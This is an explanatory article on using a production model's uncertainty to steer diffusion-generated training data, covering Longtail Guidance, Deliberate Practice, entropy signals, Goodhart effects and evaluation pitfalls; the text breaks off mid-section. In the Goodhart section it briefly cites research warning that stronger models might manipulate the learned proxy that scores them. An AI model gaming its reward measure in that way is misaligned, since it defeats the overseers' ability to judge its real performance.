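# Training data steered by the model it is meant to improve: feedback loops, blind spots and misleading measurements

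## Background: production models, rare cases and Goodhart's law

In model-steered data generation, the uncertainty of a model already in use determines what training examples a second model produces. The model in use is called the production model, and might be a classifier that names the objects in front of a self-driving car. The second model, the generator, is usually a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step to match a text prompt. Engineers use the production model's output to compute a steering signal, a number that rises with that model's uncertainty. They push the generator towards pictures that raise the signal, then train the production model further on those pictures, which are called steered data. The two central published methods are Longtail Guidance, from *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided Diffusion* (Hayden, Ye and colleagues, 2025),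 and Deliberate Practice, from *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025).

The arrangement is circular, which is appealing because effort goes where this particular model is weak. But the circularity also lets the model's faults shape its next training set and, if the team is careless, the test that should reveal them.

### Why teams want synthetic rare cases

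In Berkeley DeepDrive, a large collection of American driving video, a train appears about once for every 10,000 cars, according to Hayden and colleagues. That figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the ratio depends on what one counts. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the paper that describes the dataset, lists 34 trains and 97,000 cars among the objects tracked through video, or about one train for every 2,900 cars.

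Either way, a model has very few trains to learn from. Yu and colleagues trained a segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a class, and scored how well its regions overlapped the true ones. Cars scored 90.2 out of 100 and trains scored 0, while the mean over all 19 classes was 56.9. Adding 70,000 more images with labelled objects raised the mean to 58.3, but trains stayed at 0. Anyone who read only the mean would have seen progress and missed the failure on trains. A rare class can also be left out of the measurement. *SalienDet* (2023), a study of object detection on the same dataset, excludes trains from its analysis because the detection labels contain only 179 of them. That is a sensible statistical choice, but it leaves the performance on trains unknown.

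The usual remedy is to deploy the model, wait for odd cases to turn up, label them and retrain. Robotaxi companies do this at great scale. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a cycle in which automated systems flag cases from millions of miles a week, other software labels them, and the company retrains its models and validates them in simulation. Most teams have no such fleet, so an image generator is tempting because it can draw a train on request. But plain requests tend to produce canonical, well-posed views, which help only up to a point, so teams want to steer the generator.

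### One round of the loop

Suppose the production model is a vehicle classifier. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The team deploys the classifier and keeps a frozen copy of it.
2. The team computes the steering signal from the frozen copy's output. This works for any picture, with or without a label.
3. The generator starts on "a photo of a train". At each step the software nudges the unfinished picture in the direction that raises the signal. A coefficient, the guidance weight, sets how strong the nudge is.
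4. The picture gets a label. In both Longtail Guidance and Deliberate Practice the label is simply the class in the prompt, and no person checks it.
5. The team adds the pictures to the training set and trains the classifier further.
6. The team evaluates the result, the successor model, and deploys it if the score is good enough. The successor can then steer the next round.

The steps involve five separate roles, and nothing forces a team to give each one to a different model.

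| Role | Its part in the loop | What changes if the production model fills it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | Supplies the signal | The data fit this model's own uncertainties and miss the errors it makes with confidence |
| Generating | Produces the examples | New examples come only from what the model can already produce |
| Labelling | Supplies the answer to train towards | The model's mistakes come back as training targets |
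| Learning | Trains on the examples | Nothing: improving this model is the purpose of the loop |
| Testing | Picks the test examples or judges the answers | The score can rise with no change on real inputs |

In Longtail Guidance, the production model steers the generation of training data and learns from the result, and it is tested on real images with independent labels. The diffusion model generates the pictures and in effect also labels them, since each picture's label comes from its prompt. If a picture doesn't match its prompt, a wrong label enters the training set unnoticed. Letting the production model label the steered data would be worse, because it would supply the labels (pseudo-labels) for exactly the inputs on which it is least certain. Some language models that write their own training problems come close to filling all of these roles at once.

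*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses the term "ML model feedback loop" for cases where a model's training or validation data depend on decisions made from its earlier predictions. In the paper's example, a bank lends only to applicants whom its model approves, so its later records contain only approved loans. A good applicant whom the model wrongly rejected never appears in the data, so retraining doesn't reveal the mistake. Steered data have the same weakness in blind spots, which are kinds of input where the steering model is wrong but its signal is low.

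Industry already uses one model both to steer training data and to test the result. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic (a model that evaluates driving), all derived from one foundation model. The Critic flags poor driving, the company generates better behaviour as training data, and the Critic then verifies the fixes in simulation. Waymo writes that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework." Waymo adapts each model to its own task, and every release needs approval under a separate safety framework. Still, the Driver and the Critic could both inherit the same error from the foundation model, and the post gives no figures on how often that happens.

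### Entropy and the two kinds of uncertainty

The simplest steering signal is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

If a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the classes car, truck and train, the entropy is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. If it assigns 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the entropy in the second case is still 0.11 even if the vehicle is a train and the classifier is badly wrong.

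Entropy also mixes two kinds of uncertainty that call for different remedies. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The training data contained too few similar inputs, and adding more would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself. For example, a vehicle four pixels wide in fog could be a car or a truck, and further training won't settle which.

Researchers distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by comparing several plausible versions of the model, for instance several output layers ("heads") on top of one shared network. Hayden and colleagues illustrate the idea with three heads and three classes. The uncertainty is epistemic if each head is confident about a different class, and aleatoric if all three heads spread their probability evenly across the classes. Averaging over the heads gives nearly the same prediction in both cases, and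 so nearly the same entropy, which means that only the disagreement between heads distinguishes them.

### Rare and hard

Engineers call unusual inputs "the long tail", but Hayden and colleagues point out that the phrase covers two ideas. An input is rare if the training data contain few inputs like it, regardless of the model, and hard if a given model has disproportionate trouble with it. They want a signal that detects both kinds of input. To test their signals, they counted a test image as rare if it belonged to a class with few training images, and as hard if the model predicted the wrong label.

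The meaning of "hard" varies between papers. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) also uses "rare" for a lack of training data, but keeps "hard" for inputs that are ambiguous in themselves, such as a heavily occluded car. If a model confidently gets a clear photograph of a common vehicle wrong, the photograph is therefore "hard" by Hayden and colleagues' definition, but neither "rare" nor "hard" by Jiang and colleagues' definitions.

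The narrower usage matters in practice. Jiang and colleagues at Waymo trained five copies of a detector from different starting points and looked for objects on which the copies disagreed. Disagreement is meant to reveal what the detector has not learned, but it also picked out distant objects that had returned only a handful of laser points. More examples of those would teach the detector little, so the team discarded anything more than 50 metres away or with 200 points or fewer, and what remained was much richer in rare objects. Even a signal based on disagreement therefore needs some outside check on the objects it selects.

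### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it "for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives the popular version as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical link between a goal and its proxy.

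The goal of the steering loop is a set of examples that will reduce the production model's errors on real inputs, and the steering signal is the proxy for that goal. Neither Hayden and colleagues nor Askari-Hemmat and colleagues set out to study Goodhart effects, so applying Goodhart's law to their methods is an inference from how the loops work. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of the law.

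Regressional Goodhart is the unavoidable form of Goodhart's law. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Some of the pictures with the highest entropy will rank there because they are smudged, not because the model can learn from them. If usefulness and noise follow independent bell curves of equal width, a picture's expected usefulness is half as far from average as its signal, and steering would still help. *On Goodhart's law* finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. But when extreme noise is common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the relation reverses among the highest-scoring candidates, where a higher score goes with a worse result.

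Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the region where the link between proxy and goal was observed. With a very high guidance weight, the generator may produce pictures that resemble no real photograph, and high entropy on such pictures gives no information about trains or trucks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this form is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sharp. A team that raises the weight gradually may get better results for a while and then suddenly much worse ones.

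Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned models that score language models' answers, gives the example that informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. In the steering loop, if unusual scenes in real photographs tend to be dark, the generator could raise the signal by darkening an ordinary street.

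Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. A diffusion model that follows a gradient has no goals, so this form is mostly absent from the basic loop. It could enter if the team also collected pictures from outside, since someone who knew the signal could upload falsely labeled pictures that score high. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this form aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their proxy, but it warned that later models might be able to.

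### Three meanings of "evaluated on steered data"

When someone reports that a model improved on the data it steered, the phrase can mean three quite different measurements.

Hayden and colleagues report scores for the production model on its own guided pictures. The probability of the correct class can fall to a third of its value on unguided pictures, while the signal more than doubles. This is fair evidence that the steering makes pictures harder for this model, but a successor's high score on the same kind of picture would be poor evidence of improvement. The successor may have learned the generator's habits, and the "correct" labels are only the prompts.

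It can also mean a score on real data that the signal selected. A team might rank 100,000 road photographs by the steering model's entropy, have people label the top 1,000 and test on those. The labels may be correct, but the sample consists mostly of photographs the steering model was uncertain about and includes few of its confident mistakes. A higher score on this test reflects a real improvement on those photographs but may be weak evidence of improvement on the other 99,000.

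Success can also mean that the signal itself falls, as when average entropy drops from 1.03 before retraining to 0.11 after. This measurement needs no labels, so it is easy to make, but it is the weakest of the three. In the example with car, truck and train, entropy drops to 0.11 whichever class receives the 0.98, so retraining that made the classifier confidently wrong would look the same as success. The closest parallel in Manheim and Garrabrant is a teacher who changes the grades.

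The alternative is a sealed real test set, which the team draws without using the steering signal and never consults during training or tuning. Both central papers report their main accuracy figures on real images, and Hayden and colleagues recommend deploying a model only if it performs satisfactorily on non-synthetic data. In Deliberate Practice, a plateau in accuracy on real validation images triggers each new batch of synthetic images, so the validation images influence training and are not a sealed test set. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on a separate real set.

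Such a test needs a very large random sample when the cases are rare. At one train per 10,000 cars, a sample with 100 trains would contain about a million cars, and a result based on 100 trains would still have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way. Selecting test images by class name requires fewer images and keeps the steering signal out of the selection. ImageNet-LT, one of the benchmarks that Hayden and colleagues use, has a very uneven training set but a validation set balanced across all 1,000 classes. However, this method works only for rare cases that already have their own class name. Jiang and colleagues mention pedestrians in Halloween costumes, who are labeled just "pedestrian". A search by class will not single them out, so the steering signal becomes the obvious way to find them.

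## How a model's uncertainty steers a data generator

A steering signal is enough to rank existing photographs, but guiding a generator also requires knowing which small changes to an unfinished picture would raise that signal. Diffusion models suit this job because they build a picture gradually, so the software can correct it dozens of times along the way.

### From noise to a picture

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real pictures, from a faint grain to almost pure static, and having a network predict that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Hayden and colleagues use 50 steps per picture.

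The mixing rule is

noisy picture = √α · clean picture + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α rises from nearly 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end. Since the network predicts the noise, the software can rearrange the rule at any step and estimate the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (x − √(1 − α) · ε) / √α.

Here x is the current noisy picture, ε is the predicted noise and x̂₀ is the estimate. The software then mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before and repeats. The estimates start out blurry and end up sharp. Longtail Guidance and Deliberate Practice both compute their signal on this estimate.

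Most image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and a separate network, called a decoder, expands the finished latent into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator that Longtail Guidance uses, a latent of 16,384 numbers represents a picture with 786,432 colour values.

### Bending the process with another model's gradient

Guidance means pushing a diffusion model towards pictures with some chosen property. According to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), it changes only the reconstruction, not the noising process. Text prompts usually work through classifier-free guidance, in which the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the software amplifies the difference.

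Classifier guidance uses a second model instead. At each step, the software computes the gradient of that model's output, which lists how much the output would change if each number in the picture increased slightly. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a model's weights, but guidance keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture.

Classifier guidance normally makes an image look more like its class, so it produces typical examples. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (Singh, Verma and Ojha, 2026) reverses the sign of the guidance gradient to produce rare examples instead, and adds a second guidance term, computed on the estimated clean image, to keep them realistic. The method targets images that a classifier scores as unlikely for their class, which may not be the ones a particular production model still needs to learn.

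A classifier trained only on clean photographs gives unreliable outputs on static, so standard classifier guidance uses a classifier trained on noisy pictures. Hayden and colleagues point out that both ways of getting such a classifier have drawbacks. If a team trains a noise-tolerant copy of its production model, the copy's weaknesses may differ from those of the model in use. If the team deploys the noise-tolerant model instead, that model uses part of its capacity to handle static that never appears in camera images.

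### Longtail Guidance, one step at a time

Longtail Guidance avoids both options by showing the production model the estimate of the finished picture and never the noisy one. The prompt is simply "a photo of" the class. One of the 50 steps goes as follows:

1. The diffusion model predicts the noise in the current latent, and the software uses that prediction to estimate the finished latent.
2. The decoder turns the estimate into an ordinary picture.
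3. The frozen production model processes the picture, and the software computes the steering signal from its output.
4. The software traces the gradient of the signal back through the production model, the decoder and the estimate to the current latent.
5. It adjusts the noise prediction so that the next latent will have a higher signal.
6. It takes a normal denoising step with the adjusted prediction.

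Step 5 uses this formula:

ε̂ₜ = ε_θ(zₜ, t) − w · σₜ · ∇f(D(P(zₜ)))

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| t | The current step |
| zₜ | The noisy latent at step t |
| ε_θ(zₜ, t) | The diffusion model's own noise prediction (θ stands for its weights) |
| P | The calculation that estimates the finished latent |
| D | The decoder, which turns a latent into a picture |
| f | The steering signal, computed from the production model's output |
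| ∇ | The gradient with respect to zₜ |
| σₜ | The noise level at step t |
| w | The guidance weight |
| ε̂ₜ | The adjusted noise prediction |

The minus sign helps raise f because the sampler subtracts predicted noise, so predicting less noise in some direction leaves more of that direction in the picture. For example, a single latent number might have a current value of 1.0 at a step where α is 0.5 and the noise level is 0.707. If the predicted noise is 0.6, the estimated clean value is 0.81. If raising this number would raise the signal, with a gradient of 0.02, and the guidance weight is 10, the adjusted noise prediction is 0.6 − 10 × 0.707 × 0.02, or about 0.46, and the estimated clean value rises to 0.96.

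Guidance doesn't change any weights in the diffusion model or the production model. It does slow generation, mostly because the gradient has to pass through the decoder. On eight H100 chips, Hayden and colleagues generated 6.32 pictures a second without guidance and 1.01 with it. An earlier method, Universal Guidance, also works on decoded estimates, but it repeats and refines each step many times. When Hayden and colleagues gave it the same kind of signal, it raised the signal by producing pictures that no longer resembled the training data.

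Hayden and colleagues alternate between generating pictures and training. In most of their experiments on small datasets, they generated a new batch every five epochs (passes through the training data) until the synthetic pictures outnumbered the real ones by 20 or 30 to one. Generating the pictures in stages worked better than generating them all at once, and they suspect this is because the production model's weaknesses change as it trains.

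Steering with the production model targets that model's own weaknesses, which a large general-purpose model may not share, even though it might judge difficulty better. Some rival methods steer with CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with text. Hayden and colleagues compared CLIP with their own classifier on a dataset of flowers. Overall accuracy was similar, at 71.2% for CLIP and 74.1% for the classifier, but accuracy on individual classes differed by about 34 percentage points on average. Examples chosen for CLIP's weaknesses would therefore often miss the classifier's.

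### Why training on clean pictures is enough

This works even though the estimated picture is imperfect for much of the process. Hayden and colleagues' explanation is that the estimate starts to look like a photograph long before the noisy latent does. In their examples, decoded estimates resembled natural images within the first 10% of the steps, while directly decoded noisy latents still showed noise artefacts through the first 90%.

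They also measured the gap with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures as summarised by a standard vision network. The decoded estimates were much closer to real training pictures for nearly the whole process.

This affects how much the gradient can change the picture. When the production model worked on the estimates, different guidance weights produced clearly different signals within the first quarter of the steps, while the picture's layout could still change. Guidance had no useful effect on the decoded noisy latents until the last 5% of the steps, when the diffusion model could change little of the content. Although the early estimates are closer to real pictures, they are blurry and therefore still unfamiliar inputs, and some of the uncertainty they cause may come from the blur.

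### The Epistemic Head

Longtail Guidance works with any signal that has a gradient, including plain entropy. Hayden and colleagues wanted a signal that also captures epistemic uncertainty, but the usual tools for measuring it are awkward. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same picture through a model perhaps 50 times, switching off random parts of the model each time, and doesn't give a convenient gradient. An ensemble of three to five separately trained models does give a convenient gradient, but the software must hold all the models in memory at once.

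The alternative, the Epistemic Head, keeps one shared network and adds K copies of its last layer. If all the copies learned the same thing from each example, they would end up nearly identical and their predictions would rarely differ. Two training rules address this problem.

An "oracle loss" updates only the head with the lowest loss on each example. Suppose a picture shows a train, and three heads give the class "train" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their losses (the negative logarithms) are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, so only the first head learns from this picture. Over many pictures the heads become more different, because each learns from a different part of the data.

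A "stop-gradient" then keeps these updates from reaching the shared network. The original last layer also stays in place, so the production model's predictions don't change. With five heads and 1,000 classes, the additions amount to 4.44% of the parameters of ViT-B, a common image model.

The disagreement formula is

f(x) = H(average of the heads' predictions) − average of H(each head's prediction),

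where H is entropy. The left-hand term is the total uncertainty. The term that the formula subtracts is the uncertainty that the heads have individually, which stands for ambiguity in the picture. What remains is the part that comes from disagreement. Here are four cases with three heads and the classes car, truck and train, where a "confident" head gives one class 0.98 and the others 0.01 each:

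| Heads' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each confident in a different class | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Two confident in car, one in truck | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| All three undecided (⅓ for each class) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| All three confident in truck | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

The disagreement score distinguishes heads that contradict each other from heads that are undecided, as intended. But like entropy, it stays low in the bottom row even if the vehicle is a train.

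Because the oracle loss is designed to push the heads apart, some of their disagreement may reflect how the training data was divided among them rather than a gap in that data. Hayden and colleagues tested disagreement as a signal on real test images from ImageNet-LT, where it picked out rare or misclassified images better than entropy or an independently trained ensemble did. This is decent evidence that the signal is useful on photographs, but the test didn't cover images that a generator had altered to increase the disagreement.

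More heads don't always help. On Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the retrained classifier's accuracy was 81.2% with three heads, 82.0% with five, 80.6% with seven and 79.9% with nine. Hayden and colleagues think the decline comes from the oracle loss, since each of K heads learns from only about one example in K. The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs. The 82.0% is also the paper's main result for Pets, which suggests that the team chose the number of heads using the same images it used for the final score.

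Steering by total uncertainty, the left-hand term of the formula, gave slightly better classifiers than steering by epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty alone. Hayden and colleagues suggest this is because several of their datasets contain very similar classes, for which borderline pictures are useful training material. The results they label "Epistemic" therefore appear to come from a signal that doesn't distinguish disagreement from ambiguity. It steers the generator as strongly toward pictures that leave all three heads undecided as toward pictures on which the heads contradict each other. On four small datasets, the average gain over ordinary entropy was less than one percentage point.

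### Deliberate Practice

Deliberate Practice applies the same kind of gradient in a harsher setting. The team has the names of the classes and some real labelled pictures for validation, but no real training pictures at all. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues proceed like this:

1. Generate an initial set of pictures from the class names, without any steering, and start training a classifier on them.
2. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the real validation pictures at regular intervals.
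3. When accuracy has failed to improve for a set number of checks, generate a new batch, steering towards pictures on which the current classifier has high entropy.
4. Add the new batch to the old pictures and resume training at a constant learning rate.
5. Repeat until the final phase, then lower the learning rate and add no more data.

In an example run on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training began with 130,000 pictures, and the team added another 130,000 at each of two plateaus. Training loss jumped each time, as expected when the new pictures were picked for being difficult, while accuracy on real pictures improved. Training loss is therefore a poor guide to progress in this kind of loop.

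As in Longtail Guidance, the software computes the signal on the estimated clean picture and adds its gradient to the generator's own direction. There are no extra heads, so the signal is the entropy of a single classifier. The paper's formula for the noise prediction has a plus sign where Longtail Guidance has a minus, but its algorithm adds the gradient to the "score" (the direction towards likelier pictures), which under the usual convention corresponds to a minus in that formula.

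That classifier has never trained on a real photograph. Early in training, its uncertainty mostly reflects which of the generator's pictures it has seen, and the same things might not confuse it on a real road. The validation set partly corrects for this by determining when to generate, but the classifier's entropy alone determines what to generate.

### Guided sampling as a shortcut for pruning

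Before this method, a team that wanted difficult synthetic images could generate a huge pool and keep only those with the highest entropy. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues argue that guided sampling gives roughly the same result without generating images only to discard them.

Let p(x) be the probability that the unguided generator produces picture x. Pruning replaces it with a new distribution,

q(x) = π(x) · p(x),

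where the weight π(x) is large for pictures worth keeping. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so

∇ log q(x) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log π(x).

The diffusion model's noise prediction is a rescaled version of ∇ log p(x), so to sample from q, the software only has to add ∇ log π(x) at each step. If log π(x) equals the entropy times a guidance weight ω, plus a constant, then the added term is ω times the gradient of the entropy, which is the term Deliberate Practice uses.

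Suppose the unguided generator produces two pictures equally often, one with an entropy of 1.03 and one with 0.11. With ω = 2, the ideal guided generator would produce the higher-entropy picture about 6.3 times as often as the other, since e^(2 × 0.92) ≈ 6.3.

This is an approximation for three reasons. Ordinary pruning either keeps a picture or discards it, while π changes smoothly. Partway through the process, the exact correction would average over every picture the current noise could become, but the software uses a single estimate. Finally, a pruned set contains only pictures that the unguided generator made, whereas an inaccurate gradient can lead to a picture that the unguided generator would almost never make.

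Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared pruning with guidance on ImageNet-100. They trained a classifier on 130,000 pictures and then added 130,000 more, either the highest-entropy ones from a pool of up to 2.4 million or ones made directly with guidance. With both methods, accuracy rose and then fell in a similar way as selection became stronger. A guided picture took 1.82 times as long to make as an ordinary one, but the guided method needed only about a fifth of the compute to reach similar accuracy. These figures imply that pruning needed roughly nine ordinary pictures for each one it kept.

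The paper also analyses a simple linear classifier mathematically and finds that training on examples near the decision boundary can reach a given accuracy with less data. The result depends on how well the model that selects the examples agrees with the true boundary. The paper also assumes that every selected example is labelled correctly, which a text prompt can't guarantee.

### Where the idea came from

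Deliberate Practice grew out of an earlier method by several of the same researchers. In *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on an unbalanced set of real photographs, used its feedback once to generate a large set of synthetic pictures, and then trained a new classifier from scratch on both sets.

Their sampling rule combines three directions. One leads towards realistic pictures, another towards pictures that match the prompt, and the last towards pictures that are useful to the classifier. They tried three measures of usefulness:

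- **Loss**, which is high when the classifier gives the prompted class a low probability. This is classifier guidance in reverse.
- **Entropy**, which ignores the prompted class.
- **Hardness**, which measures how far the classifier's output lies from what is typical for the class.

Entropy worked best on ImageNet-LT, where the retrained classifier reached 64.7% accuracy with entropy, 60.4% with loss and 56.7% with hardness. Unlike entropy, loss is high when the classifier makes a confident mistake, but it relies on the prompt being the right label. If the generator draws the wrong object and the classifier identifies it correctly, the loss is high and the steering rewards the generator's error.

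Askari-Hemmat and colleagues ran into such errors. When they prompted the generator for "sorrel", which is a horse in ImageNet, they got the plant. "Carpenter's plane" produced wooden aeroplanes, and "toucan" mostly produced drawings. To counter this, in 2023 they gave the generator a random real picture from the class along with the prompt, and blanked out random parts of that picture's encoding to keep the results varied. Longtail Guidance and Deliberate Practice prompt with text alone.

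The 2023 experiments also showed that realism is a poor measure of how useful generated pictures are for training. Of the three signals, hardness produced pictures that matched real ones best (an FID of 10.84, where lower is better), and entropy produced the worst match (21.36). Yet training with the entropy-steered pictures gave higher accuracy on real validation pictures, at 65.7% compared with 57.7% for hardness.

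The basic loop is older than diffusion models. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *SampleAhead*, trained a classifier on pictures rendered from 3D models. They divided the possible pictures into groups by object and viewing angle, measured the classifier's error rate for each group on a labelled probe set, and rendered more pictures from the groups with high error. The updated probability of drawing from group k was

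Pₖ = α · Pₖ⁰ + (1 − α) · Pₖ⁰ · e^(β · dₖ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Pₖ⁰ is the original probability, dₖ is the error rate, β sets the strength of the steering, and α (unrelated to the α in diffusion) sets how much of the original distribution to keep. The exponential has the same function as π in Deliberate Practice, but uses measured errors instead of entropy. This matters for groups of pictures that the classifier gets confidently wrong, which have a high error rate even when their entropy is low. The method needs a labelled probe set that covers every group, and it will still miss a weakness that the groups don't separate.

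### Newer ways to steer by a learner's state

Some recent methods still use a gradient to steer the generator but replace entropy with a different signal. *Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation* (2026) steers towards pictures on which the current model has a high loss and a reference model has a low one. A smudged or mislabelled picture should be hard for both models, so this score ought to filter out many of the pictures that make plain entropy unreliable. The outcome also depends on the reference model, so the score won't lead the generator to errors that both models share.

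Other methods steer the generator without a gradient. *Uncertainty-Aware ControlNet* (2025), for example, gives the generator the desired uncertainty as an input, much like a prompt. The target for each picture is drawn at random from a bell curve fitted to the uncertainty of real unlabelled scans. The targets are therefore realistic, whereas a gradient always pushes uncertainty higher.

In *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest*, Röhrich, Gleißner and colleagues (2026) solve the labelling problem by excluding generated pixels from the training loss. Their production model labels every pixel of a street scene. They find the regions where the model's predictions have the highest entropy, keep those real pixels and their human labels, and have a diffusion model paint new surroundings, so a real bus might appear in a different street.

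Another experiment tested whether uncertainty was the right way to choose regions. On a tenth of Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving, one round of choosing by uncertainty raised the average overlap score from 69.60 to 71.67. Keeping randomly chosen classes instead gave 70.61, and keeping the classes with the lowest entropy (the least uncertain ones) gave 70.06. Choosing by uncertainty therefore improved the average score by about one point over random choice.

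The order was different for trains. Their score rose only from 56.04 to 57.12 with uncertain regions, compared with 59.89 for random classes and 62.81 for random squares. It reached 65.28 after three rounds of uncertainty steering, but Röhrich and colleagues report no three-round result for random choice. These results show that a signal can help on average while doing little at first for a class on which the model does poorly. They don't show that random choice is better for trains, because scores for one rare class are noisy.

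Deliberate Practice has a close parallel in language-model training. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains a model on documents and rewritten versions of them until its progress stalls. It then updates the rewriting model to produce text that the stalled model can still learn from. Separate rewards for quality and faithfulness to the source document limit how far the rewriting can drift.

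*Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (Dobhal and Singh, 2026) casts the most doubt on using uncertainty to steer a generator. For a model that detects camouflaged animals, Dobhal and Singh sorted 4,040 unlabelled real pictures into 75 clusters and allocated 1,000 synthetic pictures mainly to the clusters where the model was most uncertain. Over eight training runs per condition, this beat a random choice of synthetic pictures by only 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the noise. The result did not detectably change when they ranked the clusters by the model's true error instead, or when they favoured the clusters with the lowest uncertainty.

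Dobhal and Singh selected from pictures generated in advance and used no gradient, so their result doesn't refute Longtail Guidance or Deliberate Practice. It also doesn't rule out a small benefit. But their explanation applies more widely, because steering both changes where the new pictures lie and makes them more concentrated, and a comparison with ordinary random pictures can't separate these effects. Dobhal and Singh separated them by keeping the same uneven budget and shuffling which clusters received it. A similar control for gradient steering would guide the generator with a different model's uncertainty at a comparable strength. The comparison with CLIP-based methods in Hayden and colleagues' paper comes closest to this control, but those methods differ from Longtail Guidance in several other ways.

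## What happens when the steering is too strong

A higher guidance weight produces pictures with a higher steering signal, but the team wants pictures that make the production model better on real inputs. How much a picture helps, its training value, is only clear after retraining, and retraining once per picture is impractical. Entropy is easy to compute, so the team uses it as a proxy for training value. The proxy works up to a point, but in both central papers accuracy on real images falls once the steering goes past that point.

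### Signal as value plus noise

Let v be a picture's training value and n everything else that affects its signal, such as blur or an odd crop. Measure both from their averages, so that the signal is

u = v + n.

Suppose v and n are independent and follow bell curves with variances V and N. If the signal is u, the noise must be u − v, so the probability of any particular v is proportional to

exp(−v² / 2V) · exp(−(u − v)² / 2N).

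This product is another bell curve in v, so its mean sits at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

−v / V + (u − v) / N = 0,

and solving for v gives

expected value given u = u · V / (V + N).

If the value and the noise have equal variances, half of any gain in signal is real. If the noise has three times the variance of the value, a quarter of the gain is real.

Under these assumptions, stronger selection keeps raising the average value of the selected pictures, but by less and less. With both variances equal to 1, the highest-signal picture out of 100 has an average signal of about 3.5 and an average value of 1.8. Out of 10,000, the averages are 5.4 and 2.7, so a hundred times as many pictures adds 0.9 to the value. If accuracy falls in a real experiment as selection gets stronger, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

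### When extreme noise is common

The most doubtful assumption is that the noise follows a bell curve. Suppose that one picture in 100 is broken and its noise has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged.

| Signal | Share of such pictures that are broken | Expected value, no broken pictures | Expected value, 1% broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
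| 4 | 7% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 39% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 91% | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 4.0 | 0.1 |

Up to a signal of 4, the broken pictures hardly matter. At a signal of 6, almost every picture is broken, and the expected value has dropped by more than 80%. A team that tested only signals up to 4 would have no warning of this drop.

This mixture is not heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense, but it behaves similarly over the range in the table. For heavy-tailed noise, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the expected value falls back to the average without selection as the required signal rises, provided the noise is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also covers a milder case, in which the goal is bounded and the noise is exponential. The expected value then rises and levels off, after which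 further selection does not help or harm.

The same paper gives a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when the noise has a thick tail. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the limit is keeping at least the top 49% of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, it is the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The correlation between entropy and training value is unknown, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 0.99.

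As long as the noise is independent of the value, steering at worst produces a set of pictures no better than unsteered ones. It can do worse if whatever inflates the signal also makes the picture harmful. For example, a picture with the wrong label can have a high signal and a negative training value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case with this kind of dependence, in which maximising the proxy minimises the goal.

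### Accuracy on real photographs rises, then falls

Hayden and colleagues varied the guidance weight on the 37 breeds of Oxford Pets and measured the retrained classifier's accuracy on real photographs. They tried guiding with entropy, with the signal from the Epistemic Head, and with energy, which is high when the classifier's raw scores are low for every class.

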